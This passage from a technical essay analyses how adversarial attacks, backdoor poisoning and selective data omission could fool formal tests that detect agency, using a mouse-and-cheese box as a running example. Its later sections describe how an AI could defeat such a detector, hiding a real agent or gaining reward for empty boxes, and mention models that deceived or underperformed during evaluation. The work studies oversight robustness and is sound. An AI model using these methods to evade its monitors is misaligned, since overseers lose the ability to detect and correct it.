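The inequality allows the whole shift to pass through T. Suppose φ is applied to a clockwork toy that always runs right. φ outputs the direction the toy ran when the cheese was mostly on the right, then the direction it ran when the cheese was mostly on the left. A simplified T returns "agent" if the two directions differ. Before the attack, φ gives probability 0.9 to "right, right" and 0.1 to "right, left", so the probability of "agent" is 0.1.

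- One attack moves 0.7 of the probability from "right, right" to "left, left". The total variation distance is 0.7, but the probability of "agent" is still 0.1.
- Another attack moves 0.7 from "right, right" to "right, left". The distance is again 0.7, and the probability of "agent" rises to 0.8.

Anyone who knows T will choose the second attack.

Any guaranteed reduction in the shift therefore has to come before T. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) applies the inequality by adding random noise to an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. If the noise follows a bell curve and the attacker's change is as large as the noise's standard deviation, the noisy versions of the original and altered images are 0.38 apart in total variation, and the classifier cannot increase that distance.

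A detector may have several learned stages before T, such as a tracker followed by a world model. *GenOS* (2026), a paper on the robustness of AI code generation, derives an error budget for such chains. A stage's defect is the largest distance between its outputs for two inputs that should count as equivalent. The distance at the end of the chain is at most the distance at the start plus the sum of the defects. If the tracker has a defect of 0.05, the world model 0.10 and the formal test 0, two recordings of equivalent scenes lead to verdict distributions at most 0.15 apart. But if an attacker can fool the tracker completely, its defect is 1 and the budget no longer guarantees anything.

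These limits protect a causal test less than they seem to, for two reasons. First, they apply to the probability of a verdict, but a detector usually reports a label. If it reports "agent" whenever the probability is above one half, a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the label. Second, a causal test uses a long record. If an attack shifts the distribution of each round by only 0.05, and φ's errors in different rounds are independent, the distributions over 100 rounds can still be up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99, apart, so the inequality rules out almost nothing.

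### Neural probabilistic circuits

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, prove a bound of this kind for a working type of image classifier. In a neural probabilistic circuit, neural networks first estimate attributes of an image, such as the colour, shape and symbol of a traffic sign. A probabilistic circuit, which is a model of how attributes and classes occur together, then gives the probability of each class for every combination of attributes. The probability of class y is

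P(y | x) = Σ P(a₁ | x) × … × P(a_K | x) × P(y | a),

where the sum runs over all combinations a = (a₁, …, a_K). The circuit learns from labelled data, so it isn't a formal layer in the strict sense. It does stay fixed during an attack, which is all the proof requires.

Chen and Zhao measure robustness by the "prediction perturbation". For each image, they consider the permitted change that moves the class probabilities furthest, measure that movement as a total variation distance, and average the result over images. Their Theorem 3.4 states that

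prediction perturbation ≤ worst shift in all attributes jointly ≤ sum of the worst shifts in each attribute,

with each shift measured and averaged in the same way. If an attacker can shift the colour by at most 0.10, the shape by 0.05 and the symbol by 0.20, the class probabilities can shift by at most 0.35.

Chen and Zhao conclude that the system's robustness depends only on the networks that recognise attributes. The theorem supports the slightly weaker claim that the upper limit on the shift doesn't depend on the circuit. The actual shift does, since a circuit that ignored colour would be immune to attacks on colour. Their more useful point is that the circuit can't amplify the networks' errors. In a standard concept bottleneck model, by contrast, the last stage multiplies concept scores by learned weights, and large weights can turn small errors in the scores into a large change in the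 verdict.

### The independence assumption

The theorem assumes that the attributes are independent given the image. The second inequality needs this assumption, but the first follows from the data processing inequality alone.

Suppose a clip is so blurred that φ assigns probability one half to the mouse and the cheese both being on the left side of the box, and one half to both being on the right. An attack makes φ place them on opposite sides, with both arrangements equally likely. The probability that the mouse is on the left is one half before and after the attack, and so is the probability that the cheese is. The separate shifts therefore sum to 0, but the joint shift is 1, because the probability that the mouse is with the cheese has fallen from 1 to 0. Agency tests are especially vulnerable to such errors because they check whether one variable follows another.

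A network that treats its outputs as independent can't represent certainty that two things are on the same side together with uncertainty about which side. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with pairs of handwritten zeros and ones. The network learned only from labels for whether the two digits differed, which didn't determine which shape was a zero. In 11 of 20 runs, it learned to read every zero as a one and every one as a zero, with high confidence. To express its uncertainty, an independent network would have to give each digit a 50% chance of being a one. That would put 25% on each of the four combinations, including the two that contradict the label. A network that predicted both digits jointly, with a suitable training objective, correctly put 50% on each of the two combinations that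 fit the label.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) replies that independence is a modelling choice, not a requirement. Several existing systems let concepts depend directly on one another, and others can express dependence through shared causes in their rules. A designer can therefore avoid assuming independence, but must then limit the joint shift directly, which is harder than checking one variable at a time. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that most systems keep the assumption because it makes computation much faster.

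### Four conditions in the mouse's box

As written, Kenton and colleagues' causal test counts any difference in probabilities between experimental conditions, however small, so a practical version needs a threshold. Without one, a toy that always runs right would seem to respond to the cheese if φ misread 4% of its runs when the cheese was on the right and 5% when it was on the left.

The following example is a new derivation, which reduces the test to the smallest set of experiments that can check one terminal edge, the arrow from the placement of the cheese to the mouse's policy. The ice stays the same throughout. The experimenter runs many rounds in each of four conditions:

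1. The cheese is mostly on the right.
2. The cheese is mostly on the left.
3. The cheese is mostly on the right, but the experimenter carries the mouse to a square chosen by coin toss, whichever way it ran.
4. The cheese is mostly on the left, and she again carries the mouse to a random square.

For each condition, once learning has settled, φ outputs the direction the mouse ran in most rounds. T returns "agent" if the outputs for conditions 1 and 2 differ and those for conditions 3 and 4 are the same.

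Conditions 1 and 2 test whether the policy responds to the cheese, and conditions 3 and 4 test whether it stops responding once the choice has no effect, as a terminal edge requires. Both directions are then equally good, so under Kenton and colleagues' assumption about ties, the mouse keeps choosing the same one.

| What is in the box | 1: cheese right | 2: cheese left | 3: cheese right, choice has no effect | 4: cheese left, choice has no effect | Verdict |
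|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, read correctly | right | left | right | right | agent |
| Device that always runs right, read correctly | right | right | right | right | no agent |
| The same device, condition 2 misread | right | **left** | right | right | agent |
| Mouse, condition 4 misread | right | left | right | **left** | no agent |
| Toy whose steering rod a magnet bends toward the cheese, read correctly | right | left | right | left | no agent |

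A single misread condition is enough to make T classify the device as an agent, or fail to classify the mouse as one. The misread device has the same readings as a correctly read mouse, and the misread mouse has the same readings as the magnetic toy. No definition applied to these four values could distinguish the cases in either pair, so improving T would not help.

In this version of the test, hiding an agent is easier than making a non-agent look like one. Of the 16 possible patterns of readings, four count as agents, and changing any one reading in any of those four gives "no agent". An attacker can therefore hide the mouse by falsifying whichever condition is easiest to falsify. With a single error, the attacker can make the always-right device look like an agent only by falsifying condition 1 or 2.

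The threshold protects against scattered errors. If φ misreads one round in 20 at random, the majority over 100 rounds will almost never be wrong. To change the reading for the device in condition 2, an attacker has to make φ misread more than half of the rounds in that condition. That is only slightly more than one eighth of all the rounds in the experiment, so φ could still be about 87% accurate overall.

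A real mouse may also be less consistent than the assumption about ties requires. If its choice has no effect, it might run right in 52 rounds out of 100 in each of conditions 3 and 4. An attacker could then change the majority in one condition from right to left by making φ misread only three of those right-hand runs. Comparing the shares of right-hand runs in the two conditions, and ignoring small differences, would prevent this.

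Running more experiments doesn't necessarily make the test safer. Kenton and colleagues' full algorithm tries many settings of the other mechanisms, and a difference in a single comparison is enough to add an arrow or remove its terminal label. This makes it harder to hide a mouse by falsifying only the ordinary conditions, because its response will show up under other settings. But each added setting also gives the attacker another chance to create a false difference.

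The example suggests that the effect of an error depends more on which variable is wrong than on how many are. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in image classifiers that use concepts, such as a visible feature of a bird. They used an image generator to reverse chosen concepts and redraw the picture. The number of concepts changed did not fully explain how often the classifier changed its prediction. The size of the change in the classifier's internal concept scores was a better predictor, because the classifier relied heavily on some concepts and hardly used others.

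### Correcting errors with a code

An error-correcting code makes valid messages so different from one another that a few errors can't turn one into another. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver who gets 010 can assume that the sender meant 000. If any two valid messages differ in at least d places, the receiver can correct up to

r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

errors, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 000 and 111, d is 3 and r is 1.

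Chen and Zhao apply this to attributes. They list the attribute patterns that are common in the data, group them by class, and let d be the smallest number of attributes in which patterns from two different classes differ. Each class's neighbourhood consists of its own patterns plus any uncommon patterns within r attributes of them.

For example, a no-entry sign might have the pattern "red, circle, slash". An attack on colour makes the network report "blue, circle, slash", a combination that matches no real sign. The original method asks the circuit how likely this combination is to be a no-entry sign and may get a very low answer. The repaired method, a *robust* neural probabilistic circuit, sees that the combination is in the neighbourhood of the no-entry sign and counts it toward that class. Its score for class y is

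Σ P(a is in the neighbourhood of class c | x) × Σ P(y | a),

where the first sum runs over all classes c and the second over the common patterns of class c. The scores are then scaled to add up to 1. If an attack only moves probability around within each neighbourhood, the prediction doesn't change at all.

Chen and Zhao tested this on images of five handwritten digits, where the task was to give their sum. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.11. When the attacker targeted one digit, the networks misread it nearly every time. The original method's accuracy on the sum fell below 40%, while the repaired method's stayed above 80%. With two digits targeted, the most errors the code can correct here, the repaired method was 37 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative. Its lead tended to shrink when the attacker targeted more than two.

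A neighbourhood can be too large. When Chen and Zhao set the radius to 5, every pattern belonged to every class's neighbourhood, and the system no longer used the image, so an attack could not change its predictions. Its accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack.

These results depend on how the researchers chose the data. In ordinary addition, changing one digit changes the sum, so d is 1 and the code can't correct any errors. Chen and Zhao used only 10 of the 100,000 possible five-digit sequences, and chose them so that any two differ in all five places. One correctly read digit is then enough to identify the sequence. The full set of German traffic signs also has a d of 1. To raise it to 3, the researchers selected some of the signs and merged them into four broad classes, such as warning signs and priority signs.

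The repaired method did no better than the original on these traffic signs, and both lost their lead over other concept-based models as the attacks became stronger. An attack on one attribute also made the networks misread others, which Chen and Zhao call attack propagation. All the diamond-shaped signs in the data were white, for example, so a network could learn to recognise white by looking for a diamond. Two wrong attributes are too many for a radius of 1. Training the networks on attacked images reduced the propagation and restored the lead over the other models.

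The attacks in these experiments also tried to cause errors in chosen attributes, rather than find any change that would alter the final class. An attacker who targeted the complete system might succeed more often, so the 80% figure is best read as an upper limit on its robustness.

### Repeated readings that fail together

In the four-condition test, d is 1, because a mouse and a device that always runs right differ only in condition 2. The radius is therefore 0. Chen and Zhao could increase d by leaving out awkward combinations of digits, but a detector can't leave out devices that resemble mice in three of the four conditions, because it has to tell them apart from mice.

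Reading each condition several times also increases d. With five readings per condition, the mouse and the device differ in five places, and a majority vote can correct up to two errors in each condition. If each reading is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. The chance of at least one error among the four conditions falls from 34% to about 3%.

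If all five readings come from the same model, an attack that fools one will probably fool all of them. Chen and Zhao mention that repeating an attribute in the data increases d. This is true of the formula, but copies from the same network output are always wrong together, so they correct no errors.

Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, measured how much independence between networks matters. They sorted small colour photographs into ten classes by combining the yes-or-no answers of many networks, with a different pattern of answers for each class. Groups of networks shared most of their layers in some versions, while every network was separate in others. The table gives each version's accuracy under the strongest attack that limited the change to each pixel.

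| Networks | Sharing | Errors the code can correct | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Groups of four share layers | 3 | 1.4% |
| 16 | Pairs share layers | 3 | 7.1% |
| 16 | None | 3 | 26.4% |
| 32 | None | 7 | 25.0% |
| 64 | None | 15 | 23.6% |

With 16 networks, all three versions used the same code, so the differences come from sharing layers. When the networks shared layers, attacks most often changed eight answers, the smallest number of places where the patterns of two classes differ. The code could correct only three wrong answers. Adding more networks raised that number from 3 to 15 but didn't improve robustness. Philippon and Gagné think this is because the longer codes gave the networks more similar tasks, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

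Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from adding concepts. When they reversed many concepts at once, their concept-based classifier was slightly more stable than a standard classifier if it used 27 concepts, but slightly less stable if it used 36. They suggest that some of the extra concepts were correlated.

An accuracy of 26.4% is still low, although a single ordinary network scored 0%. Training each of the 16 networks on attacks made against it raised the figure to 41.6% but lowered accuracy on untouched images from 85.8% to 80.7%. First results for such defences can also be too high. An earlier system of this type, whose networks shared layers in groups of four, had a reported accuracy of 57.4% under attack. Other researchers later reduced this to less than 5% by designing an attack around the system's final calculations, which had been hiding useful information from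 standard attacks.

Using separate networks does not guarantee independent errors either. Chen and Zhao used a separate network for each attribute of a traffic sign, and attacks still spread from one attribute to another because the networks had learned from the same images. For the mouse, combining different kinds of sensor would probably help more, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the middle square that registers which way the mouse pushes off. A plate under the outer squares would measure only where the mouse landed, which is a different variable.

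## Which attacks a formal layer blocks in experiments

The most direct evidence on whether fixed rules protect a detector comes from experiments with backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a chosen signal, called the trigger. Corallo and colleagues planted backdoors in image systems that used a fixed logic program and in comparable systems without one.

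### Backdoors with and without a logic program

Both systems had the same visual encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, and learned from the same data in the same way. In the ordinary network, a learned final layer turned the features into an answer. The other system used DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. Its encoder gave a probability for each possible concept, such as each digit from 0 to 9, and a fixed program added up the probabilities of all the concepts that led to the same answer. The training data had labels only for the final answers, so the encoder had to learn the concepts without labels for them.

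The comparison covered four tasks:

- **Addition.** The system sees a handwritten digit and also receives a whole number from 0 to 9, which does not come from an image. It has to give the sum.
- **Multiplication.** The inputs are the same, but the answer is the product.
- **Clothing.** The system sees one garment and receives the name of another. It has to name the garment in the image, given that the two suit the same season and go on different parts of the body.
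- **Driving.** The encoder detects 21 features of a street scene, and rules derive which of four actions the car should take: forward, stop, left or right.

The attacker could only add a trigger to 10% of the training images and change their final labels. He could not change the extra number or garment (called the context), the program or the training procedure. Corallo and colleagues tried four triggers (a small patch, a slight warping of the whole image, a change to its frequency components and a faint reflection) and ran each attack with five random seeds. The frequency trigger failed against both systems in the arithmetic tasks, although it had worked on plain digit recognition.

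In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the system to give one chosen answer for every image with the trigger. The table shows how often this happened with the other three triggers, counting only images that the system classified correctly without the trigger.

| Task and target | Ordinary network | With logic program |
|---|---|---|
| Addition: 0, 9 or 13 | 0.84–1.00 | 0.01–0.10 |
| Multiplication: 0 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 |
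| Multiplication: 13 | 0.60–0.89 | 0 |
| Clothing: bag | 0.99–1.00 | 0.80–0.82 |
| Clothing: T-shirt | 0.98–0.99 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Driving: stop | 0.52–0.98 | 0.48–0.98 |
| Driving: forward and stop at once | 0.42–1.00 | 0 |

The program made some target outputs much harder for an attacker to produce and others no harder. No two digits multiply to 13, so no misreading of the image can produce that answer. A product of 0 is easy to produce, because misreading one digit as 0 is enough. In the driving task, the rules forbid going forward and stopping together, but an attacker can still stop the car just by making the encoder falsely detect a reason to stop.

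The program did not reject answers just because they were unfamiliar. Taking no action was never the right answer in any scene of the clean driving data, yet the patch produced that answer in 99% of cases with the program and in nearly 100% without it.

The published success rates do not consistently follow their definition, which excludes images whose correct answer is already the target. For example, the breakdown for a target product of 0 includes 1,033 multiplications by 0. The failed frequency trigger also has a "success" rate of 0.19 on that target, which is the share of digit pairs whose product is 0 anyway. Some of the low success rates for addition may therefore reflect correct answers rather than attacks. This error is much too small to explain the differences between the two systems.

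### Reachability

Corallo and colleagues explain the pattern with a quantity they call reachability. Let c be the context, z the concept that the encoder reports and K(z, c) the program's answer. The reachability of a target y is

R(y) = max over z of Pr[K(z, c) = y],

where the probability is over the contexts that occur in the test. In words, it is the largest share of cases in which one fixed false concept makes the program return the attacker's answer.

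To make sums come out as 13, an attacker might make the encoder classify every digit as 8, but this works only when the context is 5. Every other false digit also works for at most one context, so if all ten contexts are equally common, the reachability of 13 is 0.10. For products, the reachability of 0 is 1 and the reachability of 13 is 0.

If the trigger always makes the encoder report the same concept, the attack can't succeed more often than the reachability, R(y). A defender can calculate this limit without training a network or running an attack. The limit fits the clothing results well. A T-shirt is compatible with four of the ten possible contexts: trousers, sandals, sneakers and bags. These contexts were common in the test, so the reachability was 0.605 instead of the 0.4 it would have been if all ten were equally common. The attacks succeeded in 58% to 59% of cases, almost every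 time in the four compatible contexts and never in the other six.

The limit no longer holds if the attacker can adapt the false concept to the context. Suppose he can see the context and has a separate trigger for each digit. He then only needs some digit that works in each case, so his highest possible success rate is

Pr[there is a z for which K(z, c) = y].

For a sum of 9 this is 1, because the digit 9 − c always works. For a sum of 13 it is 0.6, because 13 − c is a digit only when c is from 4 to 9. Only impossible answers, such as a product of 13, stay at 0. Corallo and colleagues did not test such an attacker, but an AI that controls the mouse's box could probably see where the cheese is and choose its false signals to match.

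In the driving task everything comes from the image, so no context limits the attacker. Reachability is then 1 if any combination of concepts leads to the target and 0 if none does.

### Wrong answers other than the target

A formal layer can block the attacker's target answer and still give a wrong one. If a trigger makes the encoder read every digit as 8, only about one sum in ten comes out as 13, but nearly all the other sums are wrong too. A targeted success rate counts those errors as failures of the attack.

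Corallo and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as a success. They changed each poisoned label to the next possible answer. In the addition task, the patch, warping and reflection triggers succeeded in 83% to 93% of cases with the logic program and in 56% to 98% without it. In the driving task, success rates with and without the program differed by at most 2 percentage points for all four triggers. The program helped somewhat in the clothing task, where the same three triggers succeeded in 74% to 78% of cases with it and in 98% or more without it.

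Multiplication was the exception, with attack success rates of 52% for the patch, 13% for the reflection and under 1% for the warping, compared with 80% to 91% for the ordinary network. The false labels probably explain much of this. Raising a sum by one is the same as misreading the digit as one higher, so the poisoned labels in the addition task were consistent with the program. In multiplication, however, if the digit is 6 and the context is 4, the correct answer is 24 and the false label is 25, which no digit multiplied by 4 gives. An attacker who instead calculated every false product as if the digit were one higher would give the encoder a consistent error to learn.

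Corallo and colleagues conclude that the encoder still learns the trigger and that the program only stops some of the resulting errors from reaching the target. In a plot of the encoder's features, images with the trigger formed a separate group even when the attacker had poisoned just 1% of the training data. The attack's near-perfect success in compatible clothing contexts also supports this conclusion, but it may not hold for every attack. When the warping trigger targeted a sum of 0, it succeeded in 1% of cases, which is how often the correct sum is 0 anyway. If the encoder had learned to read the trigger as 0, the attack would have succeeded in about 10% of cases.

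Their attacker could change only the final labels. They note that an attacker who could also change concept labels might teach the encoder false concepts that agree with the rules. *CAT* (2024) describes a related attack on concept bottleneck models, which learn both of their stages. The attacker plants an unusual combination of concept values in the training annotations. *Guarding the Gate* (2024), which proposes a defence, describes the attacker's goal as a model that works normally until the combination appears and then always predicts the attacker's chosen class. A formal layer blocks this route because it doesn't learn from examples, so an attacker can't train a secret combination into it. The attacker can still corrupt the labels from which φ learns.

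### Why studies of concept bottlenecks disagree

Concept bottleneck models are weaker evidence about formal layers because their second stage is learned, but researchers have attacked them more often. The results seem to conflict, mainly because the studies differed in what attackers could do and what counted as success.

Besides erasing concepts, Sinha and colleagues' attacks on bird photographs added false ones, about a third as many as the model had originally detected. An attack that did both reduced the overlap between the concepts detected before and after, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either, to between 0.20 and 0.25. These experiments can't show whether a bottleneck makes the final class easier to change, because the attacks were designed to keep it the same.

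In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) altered the pixels of bird photographs and measured how accurately networks predicted the final class. They compared three networks with the same architecture: a standard network, a concept bottleneck whose two stages they trained together, and a concept bottleneck whose stages they trained one after the other, starting with the concept stage. The standard network was the most accurate on unaltered images and under the weakest attacks. Under the strongest attack, the bottleneck with stages trained one after the other was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than the standard network.

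The bottlenecks lost that lead when the researchers applied the usual defence, which is to train the networks on attacked images. After all three networks had been trained this way, the standard network was about 9% more accurate than the bottlenecks on the birds. It was also more robust to attack strengths it had not seen in training and to two other kinds of attack.

Rasheed and colleagues argue that a bottleneck is inherently less sensitive because the concepts filter out irrelevant details of the image. They express this by comparing gradients, which measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. But the inequality they need is an assumption about what the concept stage discards. It can't follow from having two stages, because they describe their standard network as having the same two stages.

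A more recent study looks at the gap between concepts and class directly. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, considers bottlenecks whose second stage is linear, meaning that each class gets a weighted sum of the concept scores and the highest sum wins. The smallest change in the scores that lets a rival class t overtake the current class y has size

(score of y − score of t) / ‖w_t − w_y‖,

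where w_t and w_y are the lists of weights for the two classes. On 15 species of bird described by 312 concepts, this averaged 0.46 for an undefended model. That is a small change, because completely reversing a single concept is a change of 1.

Sridhar also proposes a training method that penalises small distances, and says that it raises the distance to more than 4,200 while lowering accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The detailed results don't show both in the same setting. The setting with a distance of about 4,250 lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 61.6%, and the setting that lowered it by about 2 points had a distance of 14.3.

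The larger distance can't be the smallest change that switches the prediction. Each of the 312 concept scores lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. A change of that size or less is therefore enough, as long as the model assigns some possible set of scores to a different species. The study shows that the concept stage can be a weak point, but not that it is weaker than an end-to-end network, because the study didn't include one for comparison.

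Zhang and colleagues made the most useful comparison, because they attacked both a standard classifier and a concept bottleneck in two ways within one experiment. The image generator redrew birds from altered concepts, starting from a list of random numbers called the latent vector, so an attacker could search for a harmful change to either the vector or the concepts. The concepts belonged to the generator, so attacking them changed the picture rather than tampering with the classifier's internal values.

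| Attack | Strength | Standard classifier | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent vector | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The percentages are accuracies under attack on images that both models had classified the same way beforehand. The bottleneck did better than the other model against changes to the latent vector and worse against changes to the concepts. Where it did best relative to the other model, at a latent strength of 0.03, it still misclassified more than three quarters of the images.

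The bottleneck's advantage did not extend to random changes. When Zhang and colleagues added the smallest amount of random noise to the latent vector, the standard classifier changed its prediction for 27.1% of the bird images and the bottleneck for 31.4%. The bottleneck did slightly worse in all nine such comparisons, although only one difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a task with ten extra classes that closely resembled the original ones, the bottleneck was steadier than the standard classifier under latent noise when both used one common architecture, but less steady when both used another.

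Once the attacks are set side by side, most of the disagreement goes away:

| Study | What the attacker changes | What counts as success | Bottleneck compared with a standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Pixels | Different concepts, same class | No comparison |
| Rasheed and colleagues | Pixels | Different class | Better under strong attacks; worse after training on attacked images |
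| Sridhar | Concept scores | Different class | No comparison |
| Zhang and colleagues | Latent vector | Different class | Better under attack; no better under random noise |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generator's concepts | Different class | Worse under attack |

A concept stage can discard some changes that would mislead a standard network, but it also makes the verdict depend on a short list of values that an optimizer can target.

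### Attacks on agency tests themselves

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that attacks a formal agency test. MacDermott and colleagues ran their measure on simulated policies that had nothing to gain from a particular score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes a new way to measure goal-directedness and warns that a system with misaligned goals may still look competent and compliant, because good behaviour can serve those goals. It also cites earlier work in which models behaved deceptively or underperformed during evaluation, but it does not include an attempt to defeat its own measurement.

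The nearest attack targets causal discovery, the step in which Kenton and colleagues' test draws arrows between variables. *Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can leave records out but can't alter them, for instance because the source has signed each one cryptographically. The paper shows how to choose the omissions so that an algorithm learns the causal structure the attacker wants. In experiments on real and synthetic data, the attack worked against several popular algorithms.

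In the mouse's box, this could cause a toy that turns left or right at random to be classified as an agent. The attacker would delete most of the records in which the toy turned away from the cheese. The remaining records would all be true, but they would show the toy following the cheese. Neither a better φ nor a better definition of agency would prevent this.

Koyuncu and colleagues attacked algorithms that learn from passive observation, whereas Kenton and colleagues' test uses planned interventions. An experimenter who knows how many rounds she ran would notice if half the records were missing, but she might not if the AI being tested had scheduled the rounds.

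### What reachability implies for agency

There are no direct experiments, so the best available estimate comes from applying reachability to an agency test. The estimate below is an untested inference from Corallo and colleagues' results.

A logic program blocked attacks completely only when the attacker's target contradicted the program's rules. Any useful agency test can return either "agent" or "no agent", so neither verdict contradicts its rules. If all the test's variables come from the attacked perception, some set of false values will always produce the verdict the attacker wants. Reachability is then 1 for both verdicts, as it was for "stop" in the driving task, and the formal layer blocks no attacks.

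An agency detector with only two verdicts also lacks a protection that the arithmetic tasks had. An attacker who wanted a sum of 13 usually got some other wrong number, whereas any error on a clockwork toy produces the verdict "agent". The results of the untargeted attacks are therefore a better guide to how well the detector would resist attack than the impressive figures for targeted attacks on addition.

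Protection can return if some variables are beyond the attacker's reach. The four-condition test from the previous section shows how much this depends on which ones. Its verdict is "agent" if the direction of running changes with the cheese in conditions 1 and 2 but not in conditions 3 and 4, where the choice has no effect. Suppose the experimenter has trustworthy readings for some conditions and the attacker chooses the rest:

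| The attacker's aim | Readings that must be trustworthy to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Pass off a device that always runs right as an agent | Conditions 1 and 2 |
| Pass off the magnetically steered toy as an agent | Conditions 3 and 4 |
| Hide a real mouse | All four |

Securing only one reading prevents none of these attacks. If the reading in condition 2 is secure and the device really ran right, the attacker can falsify the reading in condition 1 instead. A defender who doesn't know which kind of impostor to expect needs to secure all four readings, and the verdict then no longer depends on the vulnerable camera.

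The formal layer protects better against an attacker who has only a crude tool, such as a patch that makes φ report "left" in every round. Suppose the experimenter keeps her own record of where she put the cheese and when she carried the mouse. The patch makes the reported direction the same in all four conditions, so the verdict is "no agent" whatever is in the box. The reachability of "agent" is therefore 0, and that of "no agent" is 1. By contrast, an attacker who poisons the training data of an end-to-end classifier can tie the same patch to either verdict.

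The formal layer therefore blocks an important attack by this limited attacker, since it would stop an AI from earning a reward for empty boxes by sticking one unchanging patch on the wall. But it would not help a developer who screens trained networks for hidden agents, because the harmful error in that case is a "no agent" result, which a constant false reading is enough to cause.

The protection also disappears once the false reading can vary with the experiment. An AI that can see the cheese can cover the patch in condition 1 and uncover it in condition 2. If the cheese is visible in its images, a poisoned φ could report a direction that depends on where the cheese is, without further help. The experimenter's private record is useful only to the extent that the optimizer can't tell which condition is running and the images don't show it. Hiding the condition is hard in a test that depends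 on the mouse noticing where the cheese is.

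## What explicit variables offer that an end-to-end classifier does not

### Learning agency from labels

An end-to-end classifier learns what an agent is from labelled examples, so it may learn a cue that merely tends to accompany agency. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) defines a shortcut as a false rule that holds in the training data but fails in the real world. A face or movement without a visible cause could be a shortcut for agency.

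People use the same cues, so their labels can be wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a film of moving triangles and circles by the psychologists Heider and Simmel, in which viewers saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Users of ELIZA, an early chat program, credited it with understanding because of superficial features of its language. According to *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a single particle looks alive to people if it moves along a path and speeds up. A clockwork toy can do both, and if people label it "agent", a classifier trained on those labels learns the same mistake.

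A classifier can also learn to use the surroundings as a shortcut. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, tested several types of model that recognise human actions and found that all of them tended to rely on the background. Giving classifiers an extra input that picked out the person reduced this bias by only 3.78%. *InstrAct* (2026) cites similar findings for models that combine video and text, which rely heavily on static cues even when they receive many frames. An agent classifier trained mostly on mice in cages might therefore respond to the cage rather than the mouse.

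Retraining only the last part of a network may not remove such shortcuts. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts* found them spread through all the layers. Early layers mostly picked up the misleading feature, and later layers mostly lost the relevant one.

Some classifiers have only appearance as evidence. *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex* (2019) used a classifier that separated pictures of animate and inanimate things, based on features from a standard image network. A still picture doesn't show whether anything adapts to the effects of its actions. The researchers therefore treated looking animate and having agency as separate properties, to find out which of the two the brain represents.

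### Networks trained on animacy and goals

The psychologist Amanda Woodward devised a test of whether infants attribute goals. A person or thing moves to one of two objects, such as a cake, and then the objects swap places. A girl who wanted the cake should follow it to its new position, while a suitcase that slid toward it will more likely slide to the same place again.

In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) trained two networks to predict the actor's next move in sequences of this kind, built from icons. Both networks first converted each picture into the names and positions of three things. One network also received a label for whether the actor was animate. The other could have inferred this from the training data, because animate and inanimate actors behaved differently throughout.

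With 320 training sequences, the network with the label soon made perfect predictions on new objects, while the network without it reached about 80%, rising to 87% with four times as much data. In a harder version, each sequence showed how the actor responded to one swap, and the network then had to answer a question about a second pair of objects. On new actors, the network with the label scored 100% and the network without it scored 65%.

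The 65% is a poor result because the input already contained the outcome of an intervention. Given correct names and positions, a fixed rule that checked whether the actor had followed the object or kept to the same place would have solved the task completely. The 100% is less impressive because the label revealed how the actor would behave.

A fairer experiment gave both networks two extra frames that showed whether the actor moved by itself. One network first learned to classify actors as animate from these frames, then used the result in a second stage, again with near-perfect accuracy. The other learned the whole task at once and scored between 60% and 85%, depending on the amount of data. The explicit variable improved accuracy, but "animate" here meant only that the actor had changed position between the first frame and the second. An attacker could change that label, and therefore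 the prediction, by nudging the suitcase.

Treger and Ullman also gave a video version of the test to 200 adults and eight general-purpose models. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for people and for one model from each of four companies. It includes Google's stronger model and the newer model from each of the other three.

| | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen 3.5 Plus |
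|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate actor | 75 | 63 | 37 | 84 | 85 |
| Inanimate object | 81 | 90 | 94 | 58 | 88 |

Claude Opus 4.6 usually predicted a return to the same place, even for a girl or a dog. GPT-5.2 often made the opposite mistake and predicted that a ball would follow an object. Qwen 3.5 Plus did at least as well as people in both cases, so a model can learn to distinguish animate from inanimate things without an explicit variable for animacy. Newer models may do better still. But none of these videos came from an adversary, and success on ordinary videos doesn't show which cues a model used.

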